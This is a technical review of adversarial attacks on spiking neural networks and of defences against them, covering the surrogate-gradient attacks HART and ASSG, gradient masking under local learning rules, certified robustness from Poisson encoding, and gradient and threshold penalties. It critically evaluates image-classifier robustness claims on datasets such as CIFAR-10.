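Firing rates don't fully describe what a spiking neuron does, because its response also depends on when its inputs arrive. For example, a neuron might have a threshold of 1, no leak, and a reset that subtracts 1 after each spike. The inputs (0, 0, 0, 2), (1, 1, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0, −1) all average 0.5 over four steps, but they make the neuron spike once, twice and three times, respectively. A gradient that depends only on average input is the same in all three cases.

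Hao, Bu and colleagues (2024), in *Threaten Spiking Neural Networks through Combining Rate and Temporal Information*, measure timing information by how much the ratio of firing rate to input varies among neurons with the same average input. Under simplifying assumptions about the membrane potential, they find that this quantity is proportional to

[(T − 1)(1 − λ)² + 1] / T²

where T is the number of time steps and λ is the leak factor. With eight steps, the expression is 0.016 without leak and 0.043 with λ = 0.5. With four steps and λ = 0.5, it is 0.109. If the other terms stay the same, a purely rate-based attack should miss the most in networks that leak strongly and run for few steps.

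Their attack, HART, keeps the ordinary forward pass and changes the backward pass in three ways:

1. It removes the gradient links between successive time steps.
2. It computes a gradient at each step from the neuron's actual membrane potential, using a surrogate with an adjustable shape.
3. It averages these gradients over time and passes the average to every step of the layer below.

The averaging captures the firing rate, and the membrane potentials add some information about timing. A sharper surrogate makes the time steps differ more from one another, which gives timing more influence.

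The table shows attack success rates for two versions of an 11-layer SNN on CIFAR-10 with a leak factor of 0.9.

| Network and attack | Basic gradient | RGA | HART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, FGSM | 89.9% | 94.4% | 97.2% |
| Undefended, PGD | 99.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Robustly trained, FGSM | 55.4% | 56.8% | 58.7% |
| Robustly trained, PGD | 78.6% | 74.4% | 83.5% |

With PGD, the three gradients were about equally effective against the undefended network. Against the robustly trained network, the purely rate-based gradient was less effective than the basic one, and HART was five points more effective than the basic one. An older method, which approximates the SNN as the dense network it would convert to, succeeded on only 20.8% of the images. An evaluator relying on that approximation would have missed most of the adversarial examples that HART found.

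### A surrogate for every neuron

RGA and HART use settings chosen for a whole network or neuron type. Wang and colleagues instead adapt the surrogate's sharpness to each neuron, time step and image during the attack. The surrogate curve is sharp and accurate for neurons that stay close to their threshold, and flatter for neurons far from it so that a gradient still passes through.

Let u be the membrane potential minus the threshold, and A the largest average gradient-vanishing degree the attacker will accept. Because g never rises with distance from the threshold, its area G is a concave function of distance. The average of G over many distances can't then exceed G at the average distance, by Jensen's inequality. The average degree stays at or below A if

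α ≤ ω / E|u|

where E|u| is the neuron's average distance from its threshold and ω depends on A and the type of curve. For the arctangent, ω = (2/π)tan(πA/2). With A = 0.87, this is 3.07, so a neuron with an average distance of 1 gets α = 3.1, and a neuron with an average distance of 0.1 gets α = 31.

The attack can't know this average in advance, so it estimates it in the following loop:

1. Run the current image through the network and record |u| for every neuron and time step.
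2. Update each running average M by keeping 0.9 of its old value and adding 0.1 of the new |u|. Update a second average, D, in the same way, using the difference between |u| and M.
3. Set α = ω/(M + 1.5D), which makes the curve a little flatter when the distance fluctuates.
4. Compute the gradient with these values of α, move the image and repeat.

Wang and colleagues call this the adaptive sharpness surrogate gradient (ASSG). They tune A to maximise the attack success rate. An attacker may do the same, so this tuning is a legitimate part of the test.

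They also replaced the search algorithm because PGD and Auto-PGD had not converged on robust SNNs after hundreds of steps, even with the better gradient. Their stable adaptive PGD (SA-PGD) gives each pixel its own step size and takes smaller steps where the gradient is unstable. It divides the pixel's recent average gradient by the square root of its recent average squared gradient, and caps the move. With their settings, a pixel whose gradient changes sign at every iteration moves about a third as far, before the cap, as one with an equally large gradient that keeps its sign.

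SA-PGD, which uses the cap, had the highest success rate at every number of iterations tested. A similar method without the cap improved quickly at first but fell behind Auto-PGD in longer runs.

### What the stronger attack found

Wang and colleagues tested 19-layer residual SNNs on CIFAR-10 with four types of adversarial training. One penalizes layers for amplifying changes in their input, and another adds a penalty that makes the input gradient sparse. TRADES balances clean accuracy against stable predictions. The table lists the success rates of 100-step attacks with an L∞ budget of 8/255.

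| Training | Clean accuracy | Basic gradient, Auto-PGD | HART, Auto-PGD | ASSG, Auto-PGD | ASSG, SA-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial | 78.7% | 75.4% | 77.2% | 84.1% | 88.4% |
| With amplification penalty | 80.0% | 70.8% | 73.2% | 81.5% | 86.4% |
| With sparse-gradient penalty | 77.9% | 60.8% | 65.8% | 73.8% | 77.0% |
| TRADES | 81.1% | 66.3% | 70.6% | 75.9% | 79.6% |

For standard adversarial training, the attack success rate rose from 75.4% with the basic gradient to 88.4%. Robust accuracy therefore fell by about half, from 24.6% to 11.6% if the success rate covers all test images, or from 19.4% to 9.1% if it covers only correctly classified ones.

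Most of the gain came from the new gradient, since SA-PGD had a success rate of only 75.1% with the basic triangular surrogate used in training. The rate rose to 81.1% with the best fixed sharpness and 89.5% with adaptive sharpness, so an evaluator could have gained six of those 14 points by tuning the fixed sharpness alone.

The gains were smaller on CIFAR-100. Against the network with standard adversarial training, the basic attack already succeeded on 88.2% of images, and the new attack succeeded on 93.2%. For recordings from an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness, the success rate rose from 36.1% to 49.1%.

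Some earlier attacks did worse than the basic gradient in this comparison. With Auto-PGD on the first network in the table, RGA succeeded on 63.9% of images and PDSG on 69.3%. The original papers reported otherwise, which Wang and colleagues attribute to those papers' use of short attacks, with ten or fewer steps. Their own results support this explanation, because with SA-PGD the basic gradient and HART raised the loss faster than ASSG early in the run, but ASSG overtook them later. A short test can therefore make an attack that raises the loss quickly look stronger than one that eventually raises it more.

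The overestimate was largest for parallel spiking neurons. These neurons have no reset, and their potential at each time step is a learned weighted sum of the inputs at all time steps. The table gives success rates for SA-PGD against CIFAR-10 networks with standard adversarial training.

| Neuron | Basic gradient | HART | ASSG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 75.1% | 79.5% | 88.4% |
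| Integrate-and-fire, no leak | 76.5% | 65.2% | 90.5% |
| Parallel spiking | 78.6% | 43.4% | 98.6% |

HART was more effective than the basic gradient on leaky neurons but much less effective on parallel neurons. Wang and colleagues attribute this to HART being derived from a specific neuron model. ASSG uses only the membrane potential's distance from the firing threshold, so it also works for neurons with unusual dynamics. ASSG did not always outperform HART, which succeeded on 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images with Poisson input, compared with 62.8% for ASSG.

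All these networks had some form of adversarial training. The evaluators would have learned little about which attack was better from undefended networks, because Bu's five-step PGD had already succeeded on nearly every image with the basic gradient.

### Networks that train with random feedback

The way a network learns can also make its backward pass misleading to an attacker. Backpropagation sends the error backwards through the same weights that carried the signal forwards. Some researchers consider this biologically implausible and too demanding for neuromorphic chips, so they use local learning rules. Feedback alignment replaces the weights in the backward pass with fixed random matrices. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error directly to each layer through a fixed random matrix, and a third method gives every layer its own error signal.

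*On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (Lin and Sengupta, 2025) tested SNNs trained with all three rules on two image datasets and on recordings of hand gestures. The locally trained networks seemed more robust than those trained with backpropagation, especially on CIFAR-10. But the attacks used the training rule's own backward pass, including its random matrices.

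Lin and Sengupta replaced the backward-pass weights of a small convolutional SNN with random matrices, one layer at a time, to check whether these matrices weakened the attack. FGSM became less effective with each replacement, up to four layers. This is gradient masking, because the random matrices are not part of the function that maps an image to a label.

Their hybrid attack avoids the random matrices:

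1. Build an SNN with the same architecture as the target and copy the target's weights into it.
2. Compute the gradient by ordinary backpropagation through these weights, with a surrogate for the spikes.
3. Create adversarial examples with FGSM or PGD and test them on the original network.

This attack was stronger on all three datasets than the attacks that used local gradients. In the white-box case, the copy computes the same function as the target, so the attack is a white-box attack with a better backward pass, although Lin and Sengupta describe it as using the transferability of adversarial examples. They also found the same masking in dense networks with local learning, so the learning rule causes it, not the spikes.

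The remaining robustness of these networks is uncertain. Lin and Sengupta used small networks, FGSM, and PGD with only three steps. The PGD step size was 0.07, larger than the highest CIFAR-10 budget of 16/255 (0.063), so a single step could move a pixel from its original value to the limit, and the later steps could do little to refine the attack. They report that dense networks lost more accuracy than SNNs under the hybrid FGSM attack, but a result from a one-step attack with a surrogate gradient is weak evidence that SNNs are more robust.

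### How weak attacks spoil adversarial training

A weak attack also undermines adversarial training, as it seems to have done with k-WTA. For any permitted input x′ that an attack finds,

L(f(x′), y) ≤ the maximum of L over the ε-ball

Training on x′ instead of the worst input therefore minimises a lower bound on the worst-case loss. This bound can fall because the network has become more robust or because the attack has become less effective, so training may even favour weights that make the surrogate less informative.

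In SNNs, the inner attack is usually five to ten steps of PGD with the training surrogate. Wang and colleagues trained with five steps of 4/255. Even 100 steps of Auto-PGD with the same type of gradient missed many of the adversarial examples that ASSG found, so the training attack must often have fallen well short of the maximum. Adversarial training still gave some protection, since attacks succeed almost every time on undefended SNNs with exact pixel input, while the adversarially trained networks resisted some of them.

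Replacing the inner attack with the stronger one would make training much slower. ASSG takes 15.4 seconds to run 100 steps on 256 images with one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. At that speed, attacking all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take about 50 minutes per epoch, and the attacks alone would take three and a half days over the 100 training epochs. Five steps with the basic gradient would take about two minutes per epoch.

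ASSG would lose much of its benefit in a short run. Each running average starts at 1 and keeps 0.9 of its previous value, so after five updates the starting value still has 59% of the weight. Lowering the 0.9 factor or using averages saved from earlier epochs might help, but either change would create a new training method that would need testing against an independent attack.

### An upper bound that differs between networks

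By the same inequality, the accuracy left after even the strongest attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. This bound could still fall for Wang and colleagues' networks. They found that the loss under ASSG began to level off only at around 1,000 iterations, ten times as many as in the main tests, and attack success rates rose slightly even beyond that. Changing the weight of D from 1.5 to 3.5 also raised the success rate on the first network from 88.4% to 89.3%. All the search algorithms they compared follow gradients, so an attack that uses only the network's outputs could provide an independent check.

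The gap between the bound and the true value can also differ between networks, which makes rankings unreliable. Wang and colleagues attacked residual SNNs of three depths on CIFAR-10 with SA-PGD.

| Layers | Success, basic gradient | Success, ASSG |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 75.1% | 88.4% |
| 31 | 74.3% | 87.4% |
| 43 | 71.8% | 91.4% |

The deepest of the three networks seemed the most robust under the basic gradient but was the least robust under ASSG. This reversal is consistent with the errors of a fixed surrogate building up over more layers. However, it did not occur on CIFAR-100, where ASSG attacks had the lowest success rate against the 43-layer network.

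## Random spike encoding and certified robustness

The attacks that Wang and colleagues tested succeeded far less often when the SNN received its images through a Poisson encoder. The best attack succeeded on 63.6% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 88.4% when the same architecture received exact pixel values (direct coding). The encoder's randomness may have made the network more robust, or it may only have kept the attacks from finding adversarial examples.

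### How noisy the spikes are

At each time step, a Poisson encoder makes a pixel of brightness p spike with probability p. Each draw is a Bernoulli variable with variance p(1 − p), so the average over T independent steps has variance p(1 − p)/T. For a mid-grey pixel (p = 0.5), the standard deviation is 0.25 after four steps and 0.05 after 100. The usual L∞ attack budget lets an attacker change each pixel by at most 8/255, or about 0.031. The standard deviation of the noise is about eight times this limit after four steps and 1.6 times after 100. Pure black (p = 0) and pure white (p = 1) pixels get no noise.

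Even at four steps, this noise is too small to hide an attack that changes many pixels together. In the earlier linear classifier with 3,072 weights, the noise gives the output a standard deviation of at most 0.14, while the L∞ attack shifts the output by 0.96. If Poisson coding protects a deep network, the protection must come from training on noisy inputs or from the attacker's difficulty in finding the right direction.

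That difficulty arises because the attacker computes the gradient for the random spikes produced in one run. Suppose that brightening pixel A raises the loss at a rate of 3 if pixel B spikes and lowers it at a rate of 1 if B doesn't, and that B spikes 40% of the time. On average, the loss rises at a rate of 0.6, so the attacker should brighten A. The gradient from a single run has the wrong sign 60% of the time. Averaging the gradient over 10 runs reduces this to 17%, and averaging over 50 runs reduces it to about 1%.

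### Smoothing or a weak attack

The table gives the success rates of SA-PGD with three of the gradients that Wang and colleagues compared. All the networks had standard adversarial training and ran for four time steps.

| Dataset and input | Clean accuracy | Basic gradient | HART | ASSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, direct | 78.7% | 75.1% | 79.5% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, Poisson | 71.8% | 60.6% | 63.6% | 62.8% |
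| CIFAR-100, direct | 51.9% | 88.3% | 90.8% | 93.2% |
| CIFAR-100, Poisson | 45.0% | 80.7% | 81.2% | 81.0% |

On CIFAR-10, Poisson coding lowered clean accuracy by seven percentage points. Robust accuracy was either 36.4% with Poisson coding and 11.6% with direct coding, or 26.1% and 9.1%, depending on which images the attack success rates cover.

Random spike encoding plausibly gives a real improvement in robustness. During training, the network receives many random encodings of each image and has to produce the same output for all of them, which discourages it from relying on small differences in brightness.

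But the attack on the Poisson network was also weaker. Wang and colleagues averaged only 10 gradients per step and ran 50 steps instead of 100. They also made ASSG adapt more slowly, with each running average keeping 99% of its old value at every update. If there was one update per step, the arbitrary starting value still had 61% of the weight at the end of the attack. The slower adaptation may explain why ASSG's lead over the basic gradient shrank from 13 points to two. Wang and colleagues give no results for this network with more gradients per step or more steps, so 36.4% is an upper bound that may be well above the true figure.

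Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu (2025) partly tested the weak-attack explanation in *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding*. In SNNs without adversarial training, they compared one random draw with ten for both the network's prediction and the attacker's gradient. With ten draws, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 78.8% to 84.1%, but accuracy under eight-step PGD fell from 38.9% to 33.3%. Some of the robustness measured with a single draw therefore came from the attacker's noisy gradient. They tested no more than ten draws, so it is unclear where the decline would stop.

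Varying the number of time steps cannot show whether random encoding makes networks robust by smoothing or by giving the attacker an unreliable gradient. When Mukhoty and colleagues trained networks with ten time steps instead of four, clean accuracy rose to 84.2% and accuracy under PGD fell to 30.7%. Both explanations predict this result, because more time steps mean less noise in the input, which reduces smoothing and makes the gradient more reliable.

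### From class probabilities to a guarantee

Randomised smoothing, the method that Sulam and colleagues compared with their sparse coding certificates, returns the class that a classifier predicts most often for many noisy copies of the input. A small change to the input shifts the distribution of noisy copies only slightly, so the probability of each class can't change much, and a class with a large enough lead remains the most probable.

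For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the answer is certain to stay the same for any perturbation with an L2 length below

R = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p_a) − Φ⁻¹(p_b)]

Here p_a is the probability of the winning class, p_b is the probability of the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative probability. With σ = 0.25, p_a = 0.9 and p_b = 0.1, the radius is 0.32.

Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*, observed that a Poisson encoder already supplies the noise that smoothing needs. For a single time step, they proved that the answer stays the same for any perturbation δ with

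‖δ‖₁ < (p_a − p_b)/2

where ‖δ‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values.

If the original and altered images are encoded with the same random numbers, a pixel whose brightness changes by δᵢ produces a different spike with probability |δᵢ|. The chance that any spike differs is therefore at most ‖δ‖₁, so the probability of the winning class can fall by at most ‖δ‖₁ and the runner-up's can rise by at most the same amount.

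For T steps, Mukhoty and colleagues divide the radius by T·3ᵀ⁻¹, which is 108 for four steps. They acknowledge that this factor shrinks the radius quickly and that a tighter bound may be possible. The argument with shared random numbers gives one, because the chance that any spike differs over T steps is at most T‖δ‖₁, so dividing by T is enough. The table compares the largest possible L1 radii, which apply when the winning class has a probability of 1.

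| Time steps | Published bound | Dividing by T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.083 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.0046 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.0000025 | 0.05 |

Even the larger radii are tiny compared with the perturbations used in typical attacks. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives a perturbation with an L1 norm of 96, about 770 times the four-step radius in the last column. The certificates therefore can't explain the accuracy that Poisson-coded networks keep under L∞ attacks.

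### Certified accuracy and its cost

Nobody can compute the class probabilities of a deep network exactly, so Mukhoty and colleagues estimate them for each image:

1. Encode the image 10 times, run the network on each encoding and note the most frequent class.
2. Encode it another 100 times and count how often that class wins.
3. Calculate a lower limit for p_a that holds with 99% confidence.
4. If the limit is at least 0.5, subtract 0.5 and divide by 108 to get the radius. Otherwise, abstain.

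The table shows their results for SNNs trained on clean images, with certified accuracy at two radii.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, direct coding | Clean accuracy, Poisson, one draw | Clean accuracy, Poisson, ten draws | Certified, L1 radius 0.0009 | Certified, L1 radius 0.0042 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 83.2% | 72.5% | 37.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.0% | 50.9% | 55.3% | 41.8% | 18.5% |
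| ImageNet-100 | 72.0% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 51.4% | 24.5% |
| SVHN | 95.4% | 86.1% | 91.7% | 81.7% | 41.2% |

The smallest change to an 8-bit image is one brightness level in one pixel value, an L1 length of 0.0039. The radius of 0.0009 therefore covers no change to such an image, and 0.0042 covers exactly one level in one pixel value. With the tighter bound, the same measurements would give the 37.0% of CIFAR-10 images in the last column a certified radius of 0.11, or 28 brightness levels in total, spread over any number of pixels.

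These figures might also rise with more draws. The lower limit for p_a is 0.955 if all 100 draws agree and about 0.94 if 99 agree. The last column requires 0.95, so an image was excluded if even one draw differed.

On every dataset, direct coding had higher clean accuracy than Poisson coding, by 3.7 to 16.7 points when the Poisson network averaged ten draws. The certificate also applies only to the class that wins over many draws, so a prediction from a single encoding of the image has no guarantee. Certifying one image takes 110 draws of four steps each, or 440 time steps, which cancels much of the energy saving expected of spiking networks.

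Adversarial training hardly changed the certificates. It raised certified accuracy at the largest radius from 37.0% to 38.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 18.5% to 18.7% on CIFAR-100.

Other guarantees for SNNs do not need noise. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, adapted certified training, which calculates limits on what each neuron can do for any permitted input and trains the network to keep its answer the same within those limits. The earlier LIF neuron shows why spikes make this difficult. If an attacker can set its input anywhere between 0.36 and 0.40 per step, its potential at the third step lies between 0.98 and 1.08. This range includes the threshold of 1, so the calculation has to allow for both a spike and no spike, and the uncertainty grows over layers and time steps. *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking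 Neural Network* (Seong, Kim and Ko, 2024) aims to reduce the computation such proofs need.

### Adding noise on purpose

If the robustness comes from noise, the noise doesn't have to come from a Poisson encoder. In *RSC-SNN*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2024) use randomized smoothing coding (RSC), which adds Gaussian noise to the image, clips the result to the range from 0 to 1 and passes it to an SNN with direct coding. The table shows their results for VGG5 on CIFAR-10, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 and seven PGD steps. The attack in the last column uses EOT.

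| Network and input | Clean accuracy | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, exact pixels | 91.0% | 0.1% | not reported |
| SNN, direct | 90.7% | 0.0% | not reported |
| SNN, Poisson | 83.2% | 22.2% | not reported |
| SNN, RSC with noise variance 0.1 | 80.3% | 37.3% | 28.7% |
| SNN, RSC with noise variance 0.5 | 78.7% | 58.9% | 48.9% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that RSC withstands EOT attacks, but averaging over random draws lowered accuracy by 9 to 10 points, and they do not show whether more draws would lower it further. The attack was also short, at seven steps. On ImageNet, an 18-layer SNN with RSC had only 7.4% accuracy under PGD. Its clean accuracy was 53.8%, compared with 64.4% for direct coding.

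Wu and colleagues argue that Poisson coding and randomised smoothing are conceptually equivalent, since both add noise that leaves the average input unchanged. They attribute RSC's better results to its constant noise variance. With Poisson coding, an attacker who changes a pixel's brightness also changes the variance of its noise.

A simpler explanation is that RSC adds more noise. The Poisson network ran for 16 steps on CIFAR-10, so the input from a mid-grey pixel, averaged over those steps, had a standard deviation of 0.125. RSC draws its noise once and repeats it at every step, so the noise never averages out. Its standard deviation for the same pixel after clipping is 0.28 when the variance before clipping is 0.1, and 0.40 when it is 0.5. When Wu and colleagues instead drew new Gaussian noise at every step, the network lost less clean accuracy but gained less robustness, as expected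 if averaging over time removes part of the noise.

The method comes from a certified defence, but Wu and colleagues report only accuracy under attack, without certified radii. Their results are therefore open to the same doubts as those of other randomised defences.

### Signed spikes

In 2025, Mukhoty and colleagues tried to recover clean accuracy by reducing the encoding noise. Bernoulli variance is highest at p = 0.5 and zero at p = 0. Subtracting the average image from the input moves many pixel values closer to zero, but it also makes some of them negative, and a probability can't be negative. Signed rate encoding therefore produces a spike with probability |x| for each value x, and the spike is +1 or −1 to match the sign of x.

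For example, subtracting an average brightness of 0.42 changes a pixel of 0.50 to 0.08, and its standard deviation over four steps falls from 0.25 to 0.14. A white pixel gets noisier, because a value of 1 has no variance but the new value of 0.58 does. The overall effect depends on the images. Two independent encodings of the same CIFAR-10 image differed in 994 of the 3,072 positions per time step with ordinary spikes and 942 with signed ones. With signed spikes, the number fell from 1,107 to 830 on SVHN and rose slightly on CIFAR-100, from 953 to 964.

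The table compares ordinary and signed spikes in networks trained on clean images, with one draw and an L∞ budget of 8/255.

| Dataset | Clean, ordinary | Clean, signed | PGD, ordinary | PGD, signed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.8% | 82.1% | 38.9% | 36.9% |
| SVHN | 85.7% | 89.4% | 38.8% | 35.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 50.6% | 54.7% | 18.5% | 18.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | 71.2% | 72.2% | 11.0% | 11.6% |

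With signed spikes, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and SVHN rose by three to four points and accuracy under attack fell by two to three, which fits a trade-off between accuracy and robustness controlled by noise. The CIFAR-100 result fits less well, because clean accuracy rose by four points without a drop in the average noise. Centring the data may have helped training independently of the noise. The paper gives no robustness certificates for signed spikes.

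Its largest robustness claims need caution because they come from adversarial training with an attack that changes encoded spikes directly, and this attack appears to be weak. On SVHN, the network trained this way with signed spikes had 84.0% accuracy on clean images and 92.3% when the attacker changed up to ten spike positions per time step. An attack should never raise accuracy, since the attacker can always leave the input unchanged, so this one was evidently not finding harmful changes. On CIFAR-10, a network trained the same way had 80.2% accuracy under the spike attack but 51.9% under ordinary PGD.

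### Whether the spikes contribute

A defence can also add randomness after the encoder. Wang and colleagues list stochastic gating among recent defences for SNNs. Its gates regulate which spikes pass between neurons and are meant to stop adversarial noise from spreading. The certificate for Poisson coding doesn't cover these gates, because its proof depends on noise in the input. An adaptive attack would have to average over the gates' random settings and also try a gradient computed without the gates, since such a gradient broke stochastic activation pruning.

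Mukhoty and colleagues' theorem on input noise holds for any classifier that receives random binary images, so a dense network with the same input would have the same guarantee. In a spiking network, leak, thresholds and resets affect only how often the network gives the same answer to different random encodings of an image.

A dense network with Gaussian noise could be certified against larger perturbations. With σ = 0.25, which matches the noise in a mid-grey pixel after four Poisson steps, and a winning-class probability of 0.95, the certified L2 radius is 0.41. This also covers every perturbation with an L1 length below 0.41, because L2 length never exceeds L1 length. For the same probability, the published bound for Poisson coding gives 0.0042, and dividing by T instead gives 0.11. The comparison assumes that the dense network predicts as consistently under Gaussian noise as the SNN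 does under Poisson noise.

The attack results also suggest that the robustness comes from the noise. The SNN that Wu and colleagues tested was as fragile as the dense network until they made its input random. They added no noise to the dense network, so their claim that RSC networks surpass dense ones rests on comparing a randomised defence with no defence. In the 2024 tests by Mukhoty and colleagues, a direct-coded SNN trained on images with Gaussian noise kept only 1.2% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10. But that network had no added noise at test time, so this isn't an equal comparison either.

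A fair comparison would train and test a dense and a spiking network of the same architecture on the same random images. The dense network could receive the average of the T binary images that the spiking network receives one at a time. The evaluator would then attack both networks, increasing the number of gradient samples and attack steps until accuracy stopped falling.

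## Sparse gradients and sparse weights

Random spike encoding makes an attacker's gradient noisy. Other defences train the network so that the gradient is small, or zero for most pixels. Their usual justification is a first-order estimate of the damage an attack can do. If the input x changes by δ, the loss changes by roughly δ·∇ₓL, where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. An attacker with an L∞ budget moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, so

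largest increase in loss ≈ ε‖∇ₓL‖₁

where ‖∇ₓL‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. A gradient with 3,072 entries of 0.01 has an L1 norm of 30.7. If 100 entries keep this value and the rest become zero, the norm falls to 1. But if the 100 entries grow to 0.307, the norm is the same as before and the estimate doesn't change.

The estimate is only valid very close to x, and it works poorly for spiking networks. If pixels affect the output only through spikes, the output stays constant until some neuron's spikes change, and then it jumps. The exact gradient is therefore zero at almost every input. Bu's five-step attacks fooled undefended SNNs on nearly every image, even though a zero gradient would imply, under the estimate, that no small attack can raise the loss.

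A surrogate gradient can also be zero where an attack is possible. Suppose a neuron with a threshold of 1 has a potential of −0.02 and receives 400 pixel values with weights of ±0.1. A triangular surrogate that reaches zero at a distance of 1 from the threshold is zero at this potential. But an attacker who changes every pixel by 8/255, following the signs of the weights, raises the potential to 1.23 and makes the neuron spike. The arctangent surrogate with α = 2 has a value of 0.09 at the original potential, which is small but enough for PGD to get the sign of the gradient for all 400 pixels. Proving that the neuron's output is stable would require a bound that holds throughout the ε-ball.

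### A penalty on the input gradient

In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in SNNs with Sparse Gradients*, Liu, Bu and colleagues (2024) observed that their SNN tolerated large random changes to an image but failed under small adversarial changes made with FGSM. They then compared the average and worst-case squared change in f_y, the probability the network gives to the correct class.

Let g be the gradient of f_y with respect to the pixels. To first order, random changes drawn evenly from the L∞ ball produce an average squared change of ε²‖g‖₂²/3. The worst case is ε²‖g‖₁². The ratio of the two is 3‖g‖₁²/‖g‖₂², and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

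3 ≤ worst case / average ≤ 3‖g‖₀

where ‖g‖₀ is the number of nonzero entries. For a CIFAR-10 image the ratio can be as high as 9,216, but with only 100 nonzero entries it can't exceed 300.

This limits only the ratio between the worst case and random noise, so a lower ratio doesn't necessarily mean that an attack does less damage. When the gradient changes from 3,072 entries of 0.01 to 100 entries of 0.307, the worst case stays the same, and the ratio falls from 9,216 to 300 only because random noise has 31 times as much effect.

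The training method avoids this problem, because it penalises ‖g‖₁ as a practical substitute for the number of nonzero entries. Differentiating this penalty directly made the SNNs untrainable, so Liu and colleagues approximate it as follows:

1. Run the image through the network and find the strongest wrong class. Compute f_y from the spike counts of the correct class and this rival alone.
2. Compute g with a surrogate gradient and keep only its signs, d.
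3. Run the image x + hd through the network, where h is a small step, and measure the change in f_y.
4. Add λ|f_y(x + hd) − f_y(x)|/h to the classification loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

The third step measures a change in the real spiking network, but the direction still comes from the surrogate, so training may not cover damaging directions that the surrogate misses.

The table shows results for a 16-layer wide residual SNN on CIFAR-10 with a test budget of 8/255. The attacks used several surrogate gradients as well as Bu's rate-based gradient, and an image counted as misclassified if any attempt succeeded.

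| Training | Clean accuracy | PGD, 50 steps | Auto-PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 91.0% | 14.6% | 9.1% |
| Gradient penalty | 86.6% | 11.7% | 8.3% |
| Adversarial with gradient penalty | 85.6% | 36.7% | 29.0% |

Adding the penalty to adversarial training raised accuracy under Auto-PGD by 20 points and lowered clean accuracy by five. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under the attack rose by eight points and clean accuracy fell by seven. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the loss of clean accuracy as the method's main limitation.

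The adversarial training in this comparison was weak because it used perturbations of up to 2/255, a quarter of the limit used in testing. The attacks had also not converged, since ten steps of Auto-PGD did more damage than 50 steps of PGD. Part of the paper's reasoning also describes gradient masking, because the ideal is for training to trap each image at a local minimum where gradient-based methods can't produce adversarial examples.

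A random-noise test suggests that the penalty does more than mask gradients. When each pixel changed by a random amount of up to 0.1, the network trained with the penalty alone had 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 67.5% after ordinary training. Random noise doesn't use gradients, so the penalty must have changed the network's function, at least in its average response.

The results are better evidence that the gradients became small than that they became sparse. A stronger penalty lowered the gradient's L1 and L2 norms, and its entries clustered more tightly around zero. Shrinking every entry by the same factor would have the same effects without setting any entry to zero.

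### The penalty under a stronger attack

Wang, Zhao and colleagues, who designed the adaptive surrogate attack (ASSG), tested the same penalty against a stronger baseline. They trained adversarially with the full budget of 8/255 and set the penalty's weight to 0.004, half the weight Liu and colleagues chose for the penalty alone on CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered ASSG's success rate from 88.4% to 77.0%. Clean accuracy fell by less than a point, so a less responsive network is unlikely to explain the difference. About twice as many images withstood the attack, whether the rate covers all test images or only the correctly classified ones. With the basic gradient and the same search algorithm, the penalty lowered the success rate by 14.7 points, so most of its advantage remained under ASSG, the better attack. On CIFAR-100, the advantage was 5.5 points with either gradient.

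This is good evidence that the penalty adds robustness to adversarial training, but ASSG still succeeded on 77.0% of the images. TRADES, a different kind of adversarial training, came close without penalising the gradient. ASSG's success rate against it was 79.6%, and clean accuracy was three points higher than with the penalty.

The true advantage could also be smaller than 11.4 points. The penalty acts on the gradient that all these attacks follow, so they may miss more adversarial examples in the penalised network than in the unpenalised one. One change to ASSG's settings raised the success rate to 89.3% without the penalty and 77.9% with it, which left the gap the same. An attack that uses only the network's outputs would be a more independent check. Wang, Zhao and colleagues tested the penalty only together with adversarial training, so their results do not show how well it works alone.

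### Moving neurons away from the threshold

Wang, Zhang and colleagues, a different group, consider neurons near the threshold the main weakness of trained SNNs. Their method, Threshold Guarding Optimization (TGO), adds a penalty for each membrane potential V that lies within a margin δ of the threshold:

max(0, δ − |V − V_th|)

The weight of this penalty starts at zero and increases during training, because a large weight at the start disrupts learning. TGO also adds Gaussian noise with a variance of 0.4 to the potentials.

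The better argument for the penalty is that a neuron far from its threshold needs a larger change before its output flips, which is true of the network itself and not just of the surrogate gradient. Another argument is that surrogate gradients peak at the threshold, so moving neurons away from it makes the gradient smaller and sparser, but this may only weaken the attack without making the network more robust.

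The theorem offered for the second argument does not prove it. The theorem divides the input space into regions in which every neuron keeps the same spikes, treats the network as a linear map plus a constant in each region, and bounds the damage by the strongest of these maps. This works for ReLU networks, whose output is continuous. In an SNN, the output is constant within each region, so the maps are zero and the bound implies that no attack has any effect. The bound leaves out the jumps in output between regions, which cause all the damage.

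The noise smooths these jumps but also makes other neurons sensitive to small changes in their potential. If a neuron's potential is 1 below its threshold, a rise of 0.1 would not make it spike without noise, but makes a spike about two percentage points more likely when the noise has a variance of 0.4.

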